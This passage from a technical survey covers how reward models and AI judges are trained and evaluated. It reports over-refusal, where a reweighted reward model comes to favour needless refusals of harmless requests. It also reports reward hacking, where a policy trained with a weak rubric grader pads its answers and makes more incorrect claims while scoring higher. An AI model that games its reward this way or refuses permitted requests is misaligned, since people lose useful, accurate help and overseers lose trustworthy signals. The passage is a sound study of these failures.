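| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted with three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted with fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The three-target version led the reward model to favour needless refusals. On harmless requests that only sound alarming, its accuracy on Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reweighting had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, partly because the chosen response was much longer. Restoring their weights to 1 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy and kept the improvement on Hard comparisons. Using a separate target for each subject and difficulty level, fifteen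 in all, also avoided the problem but lowered performance on RewardBench 2 more.

The weights worked for other models in the same family. Without recalculation, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights avoids estimating the susceptibilities again, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

The experiment tests a shift in style, and RM-Bench is both the target of the reweighting and the main test. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is fully independent. They report benchmark scores, not results from policies trained with the reweighted models, so it is unclear whether those models would resist a new kind of padding in a policy's responses or only the kinds that RM-Bench contains.

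### Better data or better objectives

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives reason to doubt that changing the loss has much general benefit. Among reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, Skywork's earlier model with the ordinary loss averaged 71.2 across the seven benchmarks. Two variants with altered losses, LDL-Reward and QRM, averaged 71.0 and 65.0. QRM scored highest of the three on RewardBench 2 but close to chance on PPE's human votes.

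The evidence against altered losses is limited. LDL-Reward was better on three of the seven benchmarks, and a difference of 0.2 points is too small to matter. The paper restricts its conclusion to this series of models, which doesn't include GRM, SMORM or the prompt-based methods.

GRM's advantage also varies between benchmarks. A later GRM model built on Llama 3 8B scored 91.5 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for FsfairX, and also scored higher on RewardBench 2. On the other five benchmarks, each model averaged about 65. Their training data may differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

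New objectives also seem to help most when data are scarce. Yang and colleagues found that the version of GRM with a linear scoring layer improved a Mistral 7B reward model's RewardBench score by 10.1 points with 40,000 training pairs, but by only 3.2 points with 400,000. These experiments used at most about 700,000 pairs, so they don't show whether a new objective would still help with 26 million.

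Better data produced a much larger gain, raising the average of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model by almost 16 points over its predecessor. Training data that resemble the benchmarks could explain part of this gain. The team removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, then later searched whole pairs for shorter runs and found no further contamination. Such searches can miss reworded questions, and they can't detect when training labels match a benchmark's because similar judges produced both. For example, GPT-4o and Claude models helped label Skywork's data and also labelled RewardBench 2's factuality items.

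The new 8-billion-parameter model scores 86.4 on RMB, which is higher than the rate at which human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels. Some of the improvement on RMB is therefore probably closer agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. Land and Bikel found that the model reproduces an unusually high share of suspect benchmark labels, which also supports this explanation.

Agreement with AI judges can't explain all of the model's gains. It scored 23 points higher than its predecessor on PPE's checkable section, where programs determine the right answers. Those questions come from older public tests, though, so close variants may still have entered the training data. The model also gained 11 points on RewardBench 2, which mostly uses prompts that were unreleased when Ai2 built it. By the earlier rough estimate, agreement with suspect labels could account for about 4 of those 11 points.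 The other 7 suggest a real improvement, but a test with new prompts and new human labels would be stronger evidence.

None of these experiments withholds a preference attribute from training, so they don't test generalisation to new preferences. Skywork's curation records what the user would want from each response, but the finished reward model receives only the prompt and the response.

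## Giving the reward model its criteria at judging time

A developer can tell a generative judge what the user wants from each response, which isn't possible with Skywork's scalar models. These criteria can come from people, another language model or the judge itself, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). However, a judge that writes its own criteria is still guessing what the user wants.

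### One pair of responses under two sets of criteria

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that writes its own criteria. In one example, the prompt is a request for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A only lists eleven symptoms. Response B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends consulting a healthcare provider.

The judge first writes its criteria and their weights: 40% for accuracy, 30% for comprehensiveness, 20% for clarity and 10% for helpfulness. Its stated reason for weighting accuracy so highly is that correct medical information is important. It then compares the responses on each criterion, criticises two of A's symptoms (skin lesions and vision loss) as atypical of the disease, and chooses B.

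RM-R1 reaches its verdict in prose and does not add up marks, but hypothetical marks out of 10 show how much depends on the criteria. The last column is for a user who wants a quick checklist:

| Criterion | Response A | Response B | RM-R1's weights | Weights for a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 9 | 40% | 20% |
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 8 | 30% | 20% |
| Clarity | 8 | 7 | 20% | 10% |
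| Helpfulness | 6 | 8 | 10% | 0% |
| Brevity | 9 | 3 | 0% | 50% |

B wins by 8.2 to 6.3 with RM-R1's weights, but applying the checklist weights to the same marks makes A win by 7.7 to 5.6.

Good criteria do not guarantee sound judgments. Accuracy was an appropriate criterion here, but the judge's objection to vision loss is questionable because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tried a judge trained by reinforcement learning alone, without example judgements to imitate. It emphasised relevance and organisation and chose A. They count this as a mistake because the dataset labels B as the better response. But the prompt does not specify whether the user wanted an explanation or a list, so both judges had to guess.

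### Judges that write their own criteria

DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles for each prompt, then critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained it in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate sample judgements that had given the best response the highest score. The researchers excluded cases that the sampling model always got right as too easy. In the second, reinforcement learning gave the judge a reward of 1 if it scored the best response above all the others and −1 otherwise, without checking the principles themselves.

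The judge can also vote by scoring the same responses several times, usually with different principles, and a program adds up the scores. If three judgements give response A 7, 8 and 6 and response B 8, 6 and 8, B wins by 22 to 21. A separate "meta" reward model can estimate which judgements are correct, so that the program counts only the half most likely to be right.

These are average scores on RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE:

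| Judge | Average |
|---|---|
| Scalar model with the same base model and compatible data | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM without principles | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes filtered by the meta reward model | 72.8 |

Writing out principles added 2.4 points, and using 32 votes added another 1.1 but took roughly 32 times the computation. On PPE's checkable questions, the scalar model scored 66.7, against 59.8 for a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement and 63.2 for the filtered votes. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that generative judges need stronger reasoning to check such answers thoroughly.

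An earlier experiment suggests that the quality of the principles matters. On RewardBench's hard chat items, the language model Gemma 2 27B scored 59.1 without principles, 64.0 with its own, and 68.0 with principles from GPT-4o that had already led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o scored 76.1, 75.9 and 77.8 in the same three conditions. However, selecting the principles that led to correct verdicts required the right answers, which a judge in use would not have.

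RM-R1 first sorts each prompt into chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes weighted criteria, as in the sickle-cell example. For maths and code, it solves the problem itself, then compares the responses with its solution. It was trained first on about 8,700 example judgements written by stronger models, then with reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one.

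The criteria contributed little to the 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 85.8 to 89.5. Asking the model to write criteria or solve the problem first added 0.6 points, sorting the prompts added 0.7, and the example judgements added another 0.6.

Reasoning helped more on RMB than on RewardBench. Chen, Li and colleagues trained two models on the same set of about 9,000 examples, one to write out its reasoning and one to give only the verdict. Both scored about 89 on RewardBench, but on RMB the reasoning model scored 72.0 and the verdict-only model 66.9. This is some evidence that learning the reasons behind a verdict helps a judge generalise. But GPT-4 also listed criteria before it labelled RMB, so a judge that works in a similar way may have an advantage on that benchmark.

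*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents Branch-and-Rethink, a method developed at Nvidia to stop a judge from spreading its attention over too many criteria. In the first turn, the judge selects a few of nine fixed criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. On RM-Bench, it selected an average of 2.5 criteria. In the second turn, it rereads the responses for those problems and gives a verdict. The developers wrote an order of priorities for each kind of task, such as correctness before clarity when accuracy matters most.

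The training signal is 0 for a correct verdict, a penalty for a wrong one, and a much larger penalty for breaking the required format. Without the format penalty, the model skipped the reasoning and gave only an answer. Removing the second turn lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's RMB score by 3.7 points, but training it to take three or four turns also lowered its scores. Jiao and colleagues suspect that repeated checking leads the model to invent errors.

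### What the reasoning costs

Jiao and colleagues timed several judges on two Nvidia H100 processors. The averages cover RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB:

| Judge | Type | Average score | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 73.9 | 0.015 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 78.8 | 0.25 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B | One turn | 73.9 | 5.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | One turn | 81.2 | 10.3 |
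| BR-RM-Qwen-8B (Branch-and-Rethink) | Two turns | 82.6 | 9.5 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B (Branch-and-Rethink) | Two turns | 84.2 | 15.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model is no more accurate than the scalar model of the same size and takes 340 times as long. Larger reasoning judges do better than the scalar models in this table, but Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter scalar model averages 91.9 on the same benchmarks. Agreement with suspect labels may have raised that score.

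In reinforcement learning, if the policy writes ten responses to each prompt, comparing every pair takes 45 judgements. At 9.5 seconds each, that is about seven minutes per prompt unless the judgements run in parallel. Liu, Wang and colleagues concede that generative judges are slow enough to hinder their large-scale use in this kind of training.

Jiao and colleagues reply that a noisy reward can destabilise training, so accuracy is often a tighter constraint than speed. They add that judging can run alongside policy training without delaying it. However, the judging still uses processor time.

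Another way to save time is to reason only about difficult cases. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, have a model give several quick answers and accept the most common one if at least 80% agree. About 58% of benchmark items passed this check. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.1 on RM-Bench, almost the same as RM-R1's 70.2. Even if the quick answers took no time, skipping 58% of RM-R1's reasoning would leave it more than 100 times slower than the scalar model. The check also misses errors shared by all the quick answers, such as a consistent preference for the longer response.

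### Following principles that the judge has not seen

The judges described so far mostly choose their own criteria. RewardAnything (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an 8-billion-parameter judge trained to apply principles it is given. The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as favouring clear, concise language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing.

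For the RABench test, ten language models answered prompts from RewardBench while trying to follow a given principle. Four other models then scored how well each response followed the principle. An algorithm kept the longest ranking in which at least three of the four agreed on every comparison, and two people had to approve each ranking. RABench contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of responses.

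The training data came from a similar process without the human check. RewardAnything was trained with reinforcement learning, mainly to match the consensus scores and ranking, with a larger penalty for reversing the order of two responses of very different quality. The judge scores all the responses in one pass, which avoids the 45 separate comparisons.

| Judge | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
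| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 63.0% |
| Version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardAnything's base model | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

RewardAnything almost matches GPT-4.1, a much larger model that also helped to produce the labels. As a control, the same model was tested without the principles. It was still right about two thirds of the time, probably because stronger language models write better responses and also follow principles better. The principles therefore account for about 14 points of RewardAnything's accuracy.

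The 50 test principles are new, but they come from the same authors and the same five categories as the training principles. A judge trained to reward an encouraging tone may have little difficulty rewarding a humorous one. Withholding all principles about tone from training would test whether the judge can follow a new kind of principle.

Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts, with one written principle calling for firm refusals of harmful requests, few needless refusals and gentle suggestions of alternatives. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original. On a general chat test, GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of a model trained with a Skywork reward model. This shows that a one-paragraph principle can steer training without new preference data, although GPT-4.1 is not an independent judge here.

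### Inferring the criteria from a few choices

Many users can't describe their preferences but can choose between responses. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a transformer that predicts a person's next choice from a few of their past choices, without retraining. The method assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

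The simplified transformer in the analysis averages the person's choices, weighted by the feature differences, and applies a fixed conversion learned from other people to estimate the person's weights. This biases the estimates because choices saturate. Suppose the responses in each pair differ by one unit of brevity, and a choice counts as +1 if the person picks the briefer response and −1 otherwise. The average is 0.46 if the person's weight on brevity is 1, but only 0.96 if it is 4. A conversion that is correct for a weight of 1 therefore estimates the weight of 4 as about 2.1.

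Suppose this person also gives formality a weight of 1, and a new response is one unit briefer but three units less formal than the alternative. The true difference in reward is 4 − 3 = 1, so the person would usually choose the new response. The estimated difference is 2.1 − 3 = −0.9, so the model predicts the opposite, and more choices would not correct this.

Sun and colleagues correct the bias with response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard psychological model of decisions,

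difference in reward = ½ × average choice / average response time

For weights of 1 and 4, the average times are 0.23 and 0.12 in the model's units, and the formula recovers both weights.

They conclude that adapting to new people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers. Their proof covers only a one-layer network with a fixed linear conversion, so it does not support such a broad claim. Zhu and colleagues' result implies that, under the same assumptions, ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting can recover the weights from enough varied choices, so the bias comes from how the network processes the choices rather than from the choices themselves.

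The problem did appear in a larger network. On simulated data, GPT-2 predicted 92.5% of choices correctly for people like those in its training data and 69.4% for a different kind of person. When it was also given response times, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%. The researchers also used 42 people's real food choices. With 16 example choices from unfamiliar people, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four, they raised it only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

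None of these experiments used language-model responses. The time someone takes to compare two long answers would depend heavily on their reading speed and the length of the answers, so it would be a poor measure of preference. The theory also averages choices and times over many people with the same weights, whereas a chatbot usually has one choice from one user.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a checklist written for one task, and developers increasingly use rubrics to train policies. The idea has roots in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of guiding training with a fixed set of principles. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shift to separate rubrics for each prompt in medicine, science, instruction following and work by AI agents. A language model, the grader, decides whether a response meets each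 criterion, and

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For a question about a drug, the criteria might include naming the usual dose and warning about alcohol. Criteria like these make the reward easier to inspect than a single overall score, but the policy can still exploit it.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They noted that cheap, weak graders remain a common choice. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 independently graded the same responses. The researchers then measured how often all three panel members disagreed with the training grader on criteria it had only just started to mark as met.

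With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader continued to improve.

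Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a requirement, gave credit for points the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. For example, a grader might give full credit for "stop the drug and call a doctor" when the response only advises calling a doctor.

A better grader did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. After medical training with the strong grader, panel members preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

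The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine are each met by including a particular fact or warning, and the tenth is met by making no false statements. A response that meets four of the nine and contains no errors scores 0.5. A longer response that meets seven of the nine but gives a dangerous dose fails the tenth and still scores 0.7.

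The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also used AI judges to assess overall quality and ran each training configuration only once. But all three judges agreed on the direction of the changes, and responses became longer and contained more incorrect claims as training continued.

One method can detect a failing grader without an expensive panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and a program measures how probable the policy finds the same responses without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric asks for, this probability gets closer to the probability with the rubric. Across the four main runs, the measure correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked at about the same time. It can therefore show when to stop training with a weak grader, but it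 can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for exploitation in a similar way. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a stronger model from another family grade the same responses to unfamiliar tasks. One measure is the share of criteria that the training grader marks as met but the stronger model rejects.

### Does this solve generalisation?

A judge given written criteria, such as a user's wish for short answers, doesn't have to infer them from other people's preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash did far better with a person's true criteria than without them. But someone still has to find out what those criteria are, and a judge trained only on verdicts will tend to write criteria that fit its annotators' preferences. Lai and colleagues found that such a judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

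A clear instruction does not always remove a bias. On RM-Bench, Yu and colleagues told every judge to put accuracy ahead of length and presentation. GPT-4.1's score still fell from 77.0% on Normal comparisons to 69.5% on Hard ones, where the wrong answer is more polished. RewardAnything's score fell only from 85.3% to 84.4%. Training a judge to follow principles can therefore make it much less sensitive to style, at least when the principle names the bias, which requires the developer to have noticed it.

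The wording of a principle also matters. Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything with several principles on the Hard comparisons. It scored 82.5% when told to consider only accuracy and 81.6% when told to consider length only between equally correct responses, but notably worse when told to value length and accuracy equally. "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" worked less well than the vague "Good responses are preferred". Yu and colleagues suggest that listing goals without priorities confuses the judge. But the wrong answers in these comparisons are the more detailed ones, so the judge may have followed the instruction to prefer detail.

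One recommendation is to tell the judge which goal comes first and what to do when goals conflict. This helps when the developer knows the priorities, but it does not make the judge consistent. In RMGAP, judges that ranked four responses at once rarely kept the same full ranking when a request was reworded.

The best argument for written criteria is that they are easier to correct. If a policy starts to pad its answers, a developer can add a criterion against padding instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons. *MetaRubric* (2026) automates part of this by using the policy's errors to revise and reweight the criteria during training, while preserving the original rubric's intent. This could close gaps in the rubric as they appear, but only if the revision process detects errors that the grader misses.
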